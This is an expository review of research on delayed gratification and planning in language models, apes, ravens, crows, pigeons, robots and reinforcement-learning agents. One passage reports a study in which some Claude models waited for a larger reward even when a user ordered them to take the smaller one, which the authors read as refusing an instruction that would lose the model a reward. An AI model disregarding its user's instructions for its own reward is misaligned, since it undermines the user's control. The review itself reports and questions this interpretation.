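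The personas mattered far more. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving from the personas, almost every run lasted to the end, whether or not the model could see others.

### Patience or obedience?

When a model is told that it is a child who craves sweets and then chooses to eat the marshmallow, it is playing the character well. Counting that choice as a failure of self-control confuses the character with the model. The large effects in the table are better evidence that models follow a persona than that they are impatient.

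The near-perfect results without a persona are not good evidence of patience either. The model has no appetite, and each "minute" is just another message, so there may be no temptation to resist. It has also probably learned from accounts of the marshmallow test in its training data that people admire waiting.

Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the explanations that models gave just before taking the early reward. Models playing a child mostly cited impulse or craving, while those playing a senior mostly weighed costs and benefits. Models that gave in near the end mentioned tiredness or boredom more often than those that gave in early. The researchers think the models were probably reproducing how people write about self-control rather than getting tired.

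An earlier experiment deliberately used this kind of role-play. Coletta and colleagues asked GPT-4 to complete a sentence about a child named Janice, who could have one sweet now or two in two hours. GPT-4 had Janice take the one sweet when she was described as two years old and wait when she was described as five. The researchers wanted an easy way to imitate children's behaviour, so they needed the model to follow the persona. GPT-4 was more likely to make Janice wait when the delay was the usual 15 minutes.

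In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) gave models a marshmallow task in which the user's orders conflicted with the larger reward. In one version, the model got two marshmallows for waiting through 15 rounds and one for taking, but the user ordered it to take. In the other, it got one marshmallow per round, up to 15, for taking at once and only three for waiting to the end, but the user ordered it to wait. They ran each version 20 times with each of 12 models.

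Seven models mostly obeyed both orders, and their first explanations nearly always mentioned the instruction. An eighth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also tried to obey both orders but often mistook the last round for the end of the task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini nearly always chose the larger reward in both versions. A single marshmallow task would have misclassified many of these models. Seven that took the marshmallow when told to would have looked impatient, but they also waited when told to, even though they gave up much more by waiting.

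Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 waited in every run of both versions. Bühler and colleagues conclude that these models accept an instruction to stop but refuse one that would lose them a reward. However, a model that always waited, regardless of the instruction or the reward, would produce the same results. Running the second version without any instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

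### Asking models about money and time

Most other studies of time preference in language models use the single-choice design. The model states whether it would prefer, for example, a smaller sum today or a larger one in a year, so it never has to wait.

On a standard questionnaire of this type, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. They measured this with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward A after a delay of D days has a present value of

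V = A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means less patience. The typical human k was about 0.013, at which a reward loses half its value in 77 days. The models' k values were below 0.005, so the same loss would take more than 200 days.

A curve like this describes a preference only if the model's answers are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices and that such curves fit larger models better, but its main analysis excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several reasoning models, did not show the expected pattern of choosing the later reward more often as it grew or came sooner. Newer models may be more consistent. In *EconEvals* (2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet made more patient and more consistent choices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the delay was one year.

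The wording of a prompt can also change which reward a model prefers. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. As with the marshmallow personas, the result partly reflects how the models respond to instructions.

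Choosing the larger, later reward is not always a sign of foresight. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Without a deadline in the question, some of these mistakes would have looked like patience. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

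## Saving a tool for later use

A subject in a marshmallow test mostly has to leave something alone. Other experiments ask the subject to prepare by taking an object that is useless now but will be useful later, often somewhere else. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) retells the Estonian children's story on which the psychologist Endel Tulving based this idea. In the story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has not brought a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. Tulving believed that only people could remember and prepare in this way, but he accepted that an animal that passed an equivalent "spoon test" would prove him wrong.

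### Apes that brought the tool back

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave such a test to three bonobos and three orangutans. The apes had learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, a clear panel blocked the container. Each ape had five minutes to pick from two suitable tools and six unsuitable objects before it had to leave the room. The experimenters then cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later they let the ape back in and gave it access to the container. To pass, an ape had to take a pipe out of the room, keep it and bring it back.

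The apes passed an average of seven of their 16 trials, but the orangutan Dokana passed 15 and the bonobo Joey only two. Scarf and colleagues estimate that an ape acting at random would pass about one trial in eight, given a one-in-four chance of taking a suitable tool and a one-in-two chance of bringing it back. Three of the six apes did reliably better than that. Dokana and a bonobo named Kuno also took the test with a 14-hour overnight delay. Kuno passed eight of 12 overnight trials, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, after passing seven of 16 with the shorter delay.

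The container was in view while the apes chose, so seeing it may have prompted them to pick up the pipe. In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice and could not see the apparatus when they chose. They still brought the hook back more often than expected by chance.

Mulcahy and Call designed a fourth experiment to rule out the possibility that apes simply carry objects they associate with food. New apes got the juice if they brought the hook back, but they didn't have to use it. If association explained the earlier results, these apes should have carried the hook too, but they rarely did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the other apes had saved their tools because they were going to need them.

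The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected in Science News' *Mental Leap* that the apes had been trained with the pipe and knew nothing about the other objects. He added that most of them brought the pipe back consistently only from about halfway through, as would be expected if they were learning gradually. The trial-by-trial results that Scarf and colleagues reprint give little support to this second point. The six apes passed 19 of their first 48 trials and 23 of their last 48, and three of them passed the first trial. One orangutan, Walter, passed five of his first eight trials but only one of his last eight. Povinelli's point about training is harder to answer, because it could also explain success on the first trial.

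### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

Some birds had already done well in planning experiments, but most of those experiments tested species that hide food in the wild, using food they could hide. Those birds might have had an inherited skill for hiding food and no general ability to plan. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested five hand-raised ravens on using a tool and bartering with people, which ravens do not normally do. Four birds took part in each task.

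The ravens learned to open a box by dropping in a stone, and to trade a bottle cap, or token, to a person for food. They also learned that certain other objects were no use. The next day, each bird saw the loaded box but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away, and an hour later, in a different place, let the bird choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later. The token test was the same, except that the birds chose from three trays in a row, so they could collect three tokens per trial.

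In some tests the tray also held a small treat, which the raven had to give up to take the stone or token. When the tray held the treat but no stone or token, the ravens took the treat every time. The table lists the tests in chronological order.

| Delay before the object could be used | Small treat on the tray | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
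| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

A raven choosing at random would have been right 20% to 25% of the time. The birds did not always use what they had chosen. With the 15-minute delay and no treat, they exchanged 78% of their tokens.

Kabadayi and Osvath put particular weight on the eight first trials, one for each bird in each task it took part in. The ravens chose the right object in all eight and later used it in six, so they could not have picked up the habit during the test. In their other main argument, Kabadayi and Osvath compare the second and fourth rows of the table. The ravens chose the stone and the token every time when the food was available at once, but about three-quarters of the time when it was 15 minutes away. If the birds had simply liked these objects, they should have chosen them equally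 often whatever the delay. Kabadayi and Osvath took the difference as evidence that the birds were thinking about when they would get the food.

### Was the tool already valuable?

In Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?*, the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Alex Taylor argued that a raven could pass by taking the object on the tray it liked best. Training had linked the stone and the token with excellent food and the other objects with nothing. Success on the first trial would then be unsurprising, because the raven had already learned the preference. Redshaw and Taylor published this objection with Thomas Suddendorf later in 2017.

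An experiment with children has since shown that the concern is real. The children saw a problem and later chose between two objects. They had reason to value both, but only one would solve the problem. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, note that children under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. The same children might well have seemed to plan in a test where only one object had ever been rewarded.

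Heavy training with an object is not always enough to make an animal save it, contrary to what the objection predicts. In a 2008 experiment by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, chimpanzees learned through extensive practice to swap an object for food, but failed when they had to collect the object an hour before the swap. In *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), Osvath and Persson repeated the test with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. The apes first learned to hand over a strip of metal for a piece of banana. One person then offered them a tray with the strip and three other objects, and 15 minutes later a second person, in another place, asked for the strip.

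The chimpanzee Manda chose the strip and later exchanged it in 9 of 13 trials, and the orangutan Naong did so in 11 of 13. Dunja, another orangutan, chose it in 11 of 14 but never exchanged it, because she went to sit with Naong, who took it from her every time. Osvath and Persson accept that the apes may have chosen the strip because it had brought them rewards before, and later handed it over because they had learned to do that too. But they argue that something else must also be involved, or Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees would have passed. This need not be foresight, since Osvath and Persson's apes regularly swapped objects with their keepers and may have had more reason to expect that people would keep trading.

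The strongest ape evidence against the objection comes from a 2008 study by Mathias and Helena Osvath, in which two chimpanzees and an orangutan saved a hose for sucking up fruit soup. The apes passed 79% to 86% of trials and did about as well when one of the alternatives was a grape. To test whether they simply liked the hose, the experimenters also offered them a second one. An ape that wanted the hose only for the soup should have no use for another. Redshaw and Taylor thought that this control worked and that the raven study needed one like it.

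### How value passes from food to tool

The objection has a weak point of its own. Taking a stone from a tray earns nothing at the time, so it is not obvious how association could make a bird do it. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, answered this with a simulation that used the learning model behind A-Learning, the agent that had to choose between two pits of food. As in that experiment, each action has a value, v, which moves a fraction α of the way towards the total value of whatever comes next, inborn (u) plus acquired (w). A second rule updates the acquired value of the thing perceived, s, in the same way, from what follows it, s′:

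Δw(s) = α [u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]

The second rule lets things that merely come before food become rewarding. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers rely on it. A rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

The raven sees the stone, takes it, sees the box, uses the stone and gets the food. Lind set α at 0.2, the value of the food at 6 and the starting value of every action at 1. The table shows the two rules applied to this sequence, without the small penalty Lind gave each action and with no acquired value for the stone or the box at the start.

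| Training trials completed | Acquired value of the box | Value of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

After the first trial, taking the stone has lost value because it led only to the sight of a box that had no value yet. But the food has made the box valuable, and from the second trial on, some of that value passes back to taking the stone. After eight trials, roughly the training the ravens had with the stone, taking it is worth about half as much as the food. After 35 trials, the number they had with the token, it is worth nearly as much as the food.

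The simulated animal then chooses among its possible actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βv). Lind set β to 1, which makes an action worth 3 about seven times as likely as an action worth 1. The animal takes the stone because taking stones has gained value, and it never represents the box coming back.

### How well the simulation matched the animals

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of each study, with the same settings throughout. The simulated animals chose the useful object well above chance, as the real ones did. The simulated ravens also did better than the simulated apes, because the ravens' training was longer and, unlike the apes', taught them beforehand that the other objects were worthless. Scores rose and fell at much the same points in the simulations as in the real studies. The apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse in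 the third, while the ravens did worse when the small treat was on the tray and then reached almost 100% in the last test.

Kabadayi and Osvath had used that last result as evidence that the ravens took the delay into account. In the simulation, the difference comes from how often the choice is rewarded. With a delay, a bird gets nothing when it takes the stone from the tray and gets food only when it later uses the stone, so every second experience with the stone is rewarded, whereas without a delay every one is. The test without a delay also came last, after the ravens had had many more rewarded trials.

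In their review, Scarf and colleagues expected learning by association to make animals do worse over time, because a tool that can't be used straight away should lose its value. In the simulation, the tool does lose some value, but the same mechanism restores it with each successful use after the delay.

The simulations did not match the real animals' behavior perfectly. Real ravens chose the stone more often than simulated ones did, perhaps because they had been raised by people and were used to experiments. When the treat was on the tray, the real birds' choice of the token fell further than the simulation predicted. The worst mismatch was in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment, where the real apes brought the hook back less often than the simulated apes chose it. Lind could have narrowed the gap by giving the simulated apes a larger penalty for carrying a hook without reward. He also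 thinks the connection between the hook and the juice may have been too obscure for the apes to learn, in which case the experiment was a poor control.

Lind repeated the simulation without the second rule. The stone could no longer gain value from its link to the box, and the simulated animals increasingly took the small treat. Researchers who reject associative explanations because this version fails have therefore ruled out only the simplest kind.

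### What the simulation leaves open

Lind concludes that nobody can rule out a purely associative explanation of the two studies. This is a strong argument against citing them as proof of foresight, but it isn't evidence that the animals lack foresight, since an animal that imagined the box coming back would also choose the stone. Stockholm University's press release, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, goes further than the paper and presents Lind's study as rejecting the idea that these animals plan as people do.

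Lind's simulation also makes generous assumptions. The animals already have everyday skills such as holding objects and moving between rooms, and the simulated ape has no separate action for carrying a tool out and bringing it back. If it chose correctly, it has the tool when it needs it. Real apes sometimes chose the right tool and then left it in the waiting room, so the model explains how apes choose a tool better than how they save it. Lind simulated only two studies, neither of which was the experiment with the spare hose.

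Scarf and colleagues had earlier argued that if association were enough, apes with the same training should do about equally well, and monkeys, which are good at associative learning, should pass too. Yet the apes' scores differed, and six long-tailed macaques failed every one of their 17 trials. Neither observation does much to show which explanation is right. Apes differ in curiosity and in what they have learned before, which could produce different scores under either explanation. According to Osvath and Persson, macaques did save the tool after extensive step-by-step training, which suggests that they could learn to do so but needed more help.

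Part of the dispute is over what "planning" means. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to Redshaw and his co-authors, defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animals meet this definition, although they cannot imagine anything. If planning requires predicting what will happen, the definition is too broad. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) states that the raven experiment does not demonstrate planning, and he is right under this narrower meaning.

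A learned value and a prediction should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Redshaw suggested testing this by destroying the box while the raven watches. A bird that predicts the future should lose interest in the stone immediately, whereas one that follows a learned value should keep choosing it until enough unrewarded choices have lowered that value.

### Crows with three useful tools

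Boeckle and colleagues, whose team included people from both sides of the argument, tried another way to separate the two. They taught New Caledonian crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform and a hook with a food dispenser, so all three tools had led to food. They also taught the crows the order of events, using only the tube. A crow saw the loaded apparatus for a minute, chose an object from a tray in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that.

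The test apparatus was sometimes the platform and sometimes the dispenser. The tray always held the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple. A crow that chose the most rewarded object would take the stick, which was never correct. The four crows that completed the training chose correctly in nine, seven, seven and three of ten trials, whereas choosing at random among the five objects would average two.

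Three of the crows were therefore not just taking a favourite object. Boeckle and colleagues think association is an unlikely explanation but do not completely rule it out. A crow might have learned which tool goes with which apparatus, so that seeing the dispenser made the hook more attractive five minutes later. This would require a good memory but no thought about the future. To address this, they propose, as Redshaw does, removing or destroying the apparatus before the crow chooses.

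### The same question about machines

This question is especially clear in reinforcement learning agents, because many of them learn by rules much like Lind's. An agent that picks up a key long before it reaches a locked door may have predicted needing it. Or, over thousands of attempts, the value of the treasure may have spread back to the door and then to the key.

Researchers usually answer by looking at the agent's design. A model-based agent has a component that predicts the results of its actions, which it can use to compare possible futures before it acts, while a model-free agent lacks this component. The labels are easy to misapply, though. Lind cites programs that beat human masters at Go and chess as examples of the power of associative learning, but those programs also searched through simulated future moves, so their victories do not show what association can do alone.

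A model-free agent might also learn to plan without anyone building it to. In 2019, DeepMind researchers introduced DRC, an agent they suspected of learning to plan this way. DRC is a neural network with a memory, and it runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC does better at Sokoban than MuZero, a program built to search ahead, and it improves with extra time to compute. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

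In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of an agent's neural network to find out whether the agent plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They first used probes to look for signs of a plan. A probe is a very simple program that extracts a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the eight-by-eight board, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. The probes did far better with the network's activity than similar probes did with the board alone, so the information about future moves came from the network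 and was not computed by the probes.

Bush and colleagues then watched how the contents changed while the agent was computing. The contents, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake or a gap. Several paths grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one example, the agent began with an obvious route that was blocked, dropped it and built a longer one. A stored value for each move would not produce this, but the examples are selected and could mislead.

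Finally, Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used the plan they had detected, since a probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses. They changed the activity that represented the plan so that it encoded a route of their choosing, and they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out the new plan. This result makes the study strong evidence of planning. They also found that the plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

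The result covers one agent in a small game where the whole board is visible and every move has a predictable outcome. The method also depends on guessing correctly what to look for. The agent's network is laid out like the board, so the matching part of the network was a natural place to look for the plan for a square. If Bush and colleagues had found nothing, the agent might still have been planning in some other form.

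### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models can look ahead even though they produce text one piece at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and examined the patterns of internal activity that represented particular words. Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

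The researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although this broke the rhyme. If the model had chosen its last word only on reaching it, these changes would not have altered the earlier words.

This is good evidence that the model chose the line's last word in advance and wrote towards it. It is weaker evidence of the fuller planning that Bush and colleagues looked for, in which the system also compares plans by their consequences. Association may well have supplied the candidate words, since "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and the first line mentioned a carrot. The model also had to look only one line ahead. The researchers traced the computation through a simplified copy of the model that leaves out part of what the original does, so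 they relied on the interventions in the real model to confirm their findings.

Animal researchers rarely get evidence of this kind. They can record some brain activity, and Pfeiffer and Foster reported in 2013 that cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in sequences that trace a path to a remembered goal shortly before the rat takes it. But nobody can read a raven's expectation that the box will return, replace it with an expectation that the box is gone, and repeat the choice with the same raven. With a neural network, researchers can save its exact state, change one pattern, and compare the results with and without the change. However, neither the Sokoban agent nor the language model had to keep an object through a delay. To test an AI system on the raven task in this way, researchers would first have to find out how it represents a box that is not there.

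## Tool-making and tool-choice tasks for robots and simulated agents

The ravens and apes in the planning experiments chose among finished tools. A subject has a harder problem when it must make a tool, or discover that a stone or a box can serve as one. Researchers also have more trouble working out how it reached a solution, because it may have understood the task, used a habit it already had, or combined skills it had been taught.

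### Betty's hook

In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik offered a hooked wire and a straight one to Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, and a male crow. Food was in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. Betty then bent the straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out the bucket.

The researchers then supplied only straight wire. In ten valid trials, Betty made a hook and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with unbent wire. Betty wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. Her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Weir and colleagues thought her method would probably not work on natural materials, so she was unlikely to have learned it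 in the wild.

Later fieldwork undermined that argument. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa et al., 2016) describes 18 wild-caught crows that made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the birds bent the shafts of their tools, and one did so by wedging the stem upright in a hole and pulling it sideways, much as Betty had done. The stems are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants, and the same vigorous movement would put a sharp bend in soft wire. Betty was caught in the wild as a juvenile, and she may simply have treated the wire as she would a twig.

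A fixed habit of bending twigs might explain the first experiment, but it would not produce the results of the next one. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools by bending* (2006) reports that Betty found new ways to bend aluminium strips and correctly straightened a strip on four of the five trials that required it. But she developed these techniques over several trials, and wild crows also adjust the shape of their tools while foraging, so she may have been extending a flexible skill she already had.

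Rutz and colleagues think the original study should also have given Betty a task she could solve without bending the wire. If she had bent it anyway, she would probably have been following a routine. In all but one case she tried the straight wire before bending it, which is mild evidence against a routine, although a routine could also begin with some probing. Rooks, which are related birds that have also made hooks from wire, may be a stronger case for invention because nobody has seen them use foraging tools in the wild, though they might bend twigs when they build nests.

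Children have no such habit to rely on in the hook task. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, 67 of 208 French and Serbian children made a working hook from a pipe cleaner without help, and nine- and ten-year-olds still did better than seven- and eight-year-olds.

Children readily copy the hook after a demonstration, so their difficulty lies in thinking of it themselves. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* discusses this difference between inventing a solution and being able to learn it as the "innovation gap". The gap matters for machines because most of them have had a lot of training before they are tested. If a robot bends wire after a thousand practice sessions, that is closer to a child copying the hook than to a child inventing it.

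### Raising the water level

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops pebbles into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. Researchers have turned the story into an experiment by floating food in a tube of water, just out of a bird's reach, and giving the bird objects to drop in.

In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) tested six wild-caught New Caledonian crows. They first trained the crows to drop stones down a dry tube to collapse a platform, so the crows did not have to invent stone-dropping. The tasks then tested whether the crows would drop the right objects in the right place. Each crow had 20 trials at each task, although two lost interest before the end.

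| Choice | What works | Crows as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Tube of water or tube of sand | Water | Passed |
| Sinking or floating objects | Sinking | Passed |
| Solid or hollow objects | Solid | Passed |
| Narrow or wide tube, with equal water levels | Narrow | Failed |
| Wide tube with high water or narrow tube with low water | Wide | Passed |
| Two outer tubes, one with a hidden connection to the tube holding the food | The connected tube | Failed |

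A crow could have passed the first three tasks by repeating whatever brought the food closer. A stone dropped into water raises the food by 3 or 4 millimetres, while a stone dropped into sand doesn't move it, and 20 trials give the crow many chances to notice the difference. *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm* examined the results of five articles on rooks, crows and jays and attributed the birds' success to trial-and-error learning.

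Experiments with Eurasian jays provide some evidence against an explanation based on reward alone. The jays did worse when the same rewards followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a red tube over a blue one, and when the food moved closer after each stone for no visible physical reason. They seem to have learned more easily when the rule made physical sense, which goes beyond linking an action to a reward but falls short of understanding why water rises.

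The task with the hidden connection was meant to distinguish understanding displacement from following feedback. Dropping a stone into one tube raises the water in another, which looks impossible, so a basic grasp of displacement doesn't help. A subject that only follows feedback should do well, and most eight-year-olds solve the task, usually by learning which coloured tube works. The crows failed, as jays had before them. But Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) changed the apparatus and reported the first success by a nonhuman animal on this task, in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*. The earlier failures may therefore have been due as much to the apparatus as to how crows think.

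The crows' failure to choose the narrow tube is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. The food started about 12 millimetres out of reach. Each block raised the water by 8 millimetres in the narrow tube and 2 in the wide one, so a crow needed two blocks in the narrow tube and six to nine in the wide one. Each crow had twelve blocks, so one that always used the wide tube could still get the food and had little reason to switch.

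### A robot that learned from single drops

In *Causal Learning by a Robot with Semantic-Episodic Memory in an Aesop's Fable*, Bhat and Mohan (2020) gave the water task to iCub, a humanoid robot. A green ball floated out of reach in a jar, and the robot could drop in objects that differed in colour, shape, size and weight. It had no experience with these objects.

The robot stores each informative drop as a memory. When it encounters a similar object, it recalls the earlier drop and predicts that the same amount of water will move. It then drops the object and applies one of four rules to each property, depending on whether the property has changed and whether the prediction was wrong.

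| | Prediction was right | Prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Property differs from the remembered object** | Treat the property as irrelevant | Treat it as important and store the new memory |
| **Property is the same** | Change nothing | Treat it as slightly less likely to matter |

The first object was a red cylinder that weighed 420 grams and displaced about 365 cubic centimetres of water, enough to bring the ball within reach. The second was a blue cylinder of the same size and weight. The robot correctly predicted the same displacement, so it stopped taking colour into account. The third had the same size and shape but weighed only 14 grams. The robot again predicted 365 cubic centimetres but measured 24, so it treated weight as relevant.

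Bhat and Mohan ran the procedure with eight objects in four different orders. In every case the robot ended with the same beliefs about which properties mattered, and its predictions quickly approached those of Archimedes' principle. The robot could also apply what it had learned to an object it had never dropped.

However, the designers had already solved much of the problem for the robot. They described each object by four properties, told the robot to measure displaced water, and limited its actions to dropping objects in the jar. A crow has to discover that the water level matters. The first rule could also mislead the robot. Two objects of the same size that both sink will displace the same amount of water even if one is heavier, so the robot might conclude that weight is irrelevant, although weight determines how much water a floating object displaces. Four orders out of a possible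 40,320 are too few to show how often this would happen.

The robot is good evidence that a simple comparison of memory with outcome can identify relevant properties after very few trials. Neither the robot nor Jelbert's crows invented the use of objects to raise water.

### Pigeons that pushed a box

In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees and left a crate nearby. After some failed jumps, one chimpanzee paced for a few minutes, then suddenly moved the crate, climbed on it and pulled the banana down. Köhler called this insight and contrasted it with the slow trial and error of cats in puzzle boxes.

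*'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) repeated the experiment with pigeons whose whole training the researchers controlled. The researchers taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot on the wall, wherever the spot was. Separately, they taught them to climb on a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also let the birds learn that jumping and flying at the banana did not work. No bird had pushed a box with the banana present before the test, in which the banana hung in one place and the box stood in another.

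Other pigeons had gaps in their training, so that the researchers could see which parts were necessary.

| What the birds had learned | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target, climbing and pecking, not jumping | 4 | All solved it, three of them quickly and one after 24 minutes |
| The same, but still inclined to jump | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
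| Climbing and pecking, but only aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one ended up under the banana after 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but no climbing | 2 | Stretched towards the banana and gave up, even with the box beneath it |

The slow bird in the first row had been working under bright film lights, and it finished within four minutes once somebody dimmed them. The other three looked back and forth between the box and the banana as if puzzled, then pushed the box straight to the right place. People who watched the films readily credited the birds with human thoughts.

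Epstein and colleagues explained the performance without assuming any such thoughts. The birds had come to treat the banana as important because pecking it had earned food, and having learned to push the box towards one important thing, they also pushed it towards another. Birds that had never pecked the banana did not push the box to it until they had learned to peck it. Once the box was under the banana, the bird faced the same scene in which it had learned to climb. Each step produced the cue for the next, as in the chaining that Gruber's screens were meant to prevent.

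Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested this with two pigeons trained in much the same way. One spent its first 20-minute test pushing the box around the whole arena, apparently because the researchers had not taught it to stop pushing when there was no target. After they corrected this, it solved the problem in 128 seconds, and the other took 166.

The researchers then trained the pigeons to push two boxes, only one of which they could stand on, and rewarded them equally for pushing either. A pigeon that understood what the box was for should have moved the useful one, but the birds pushed both at length and showed no preference. Epstein's pigeons had solved a new problem on the first try by combining trained behaviors, but they seem not to have needed to understand why the combination worked.

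### The artificial pigeon

Colin and Belpaeme (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon*, asked whether a standard reinforcement learning agent with the same training would do as well. Their simulated pigeon moves on a ten-by-ten grid. It can walk, peck in four directions, and jump on or off the box. A peck pushes the box in roughly the right direction, but not always to the same square. Unlike a real pigeon, the agent sees the whole grid at every step.

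The agent has two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates how promising each situation is. After every action, the agent computes

δ = R + 0.9 × v(S′) − v(S)

where v(S) is the critic's estimate before the action, v(S′) is its estimate afterwards, and R is the reward, which is 10 for success and otherwise 0. Suppose that a peck moves the box from a situation worth 2 to one worth 4. Then δ is 0.9 × 4 − 2, or 1.6. Because δ is positive, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the peck in similar situations, and the critic raises its estimate of the earlier one. The agent can thus learn from progress before it ever receives the reward.

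Colin and Belpaeme trained 20 agents on the separate skills until they succeeded 90% of the time, then gave them the banana test repeatedly. A second group of 20 got another 150,000 steps of training before the test, and a third group got no training. Few of the trained agents solved the test on the first try, whereas most of Epstein's birds had. The trained agents needed repeated trial and error but still learned far faster than the untrained group.

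The extra training made things worse. Many agents in the second group failed for a long time and then suddenly improved, and the critic's estimates rose sharply during the improvement. Colin and Belpaeme compare this with how people get stuck on a familiar method and then have an "Aha!" moment. The resemblance is in the shape of the learning curve. They suspect that the sudden improvement came when an agent began to treat the yellow banana like the green spot, but they did not examine the networks to check this.

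The simulation makes Epstein's result more impressive in one respect. The algorithm knew the parts of the task but still needed many attempts to make the step from spot to banana, which the birds made within minutes. A newer algorithm might well do better, especially if it can try out moves in a model of the world before making them, which Colin and Belpaeme list as a possible remedy.

### Learning to wield a tool

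Picking up a stick takes more control than pushing a box. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) trained a simulated arm with three joints and a gripper to drag an object to the bottom of an arena. The object started out of reach, so the arm had to use a T-, L- or I-shaped tool.

The reward guided the agent towards using the tool, so it did not have to discover that a tool would help. At each step, the agent earned up to 0.125 points for getting close to the tool, up to 1.5 for gripping it and moving its tip towards the object, and up to 3 once the tip reached the object. It earned at least 300 for finishing the task, and more for finishing quickly. Epstein's team had trained its pigeons in a similar way, by rewarding each small advance.

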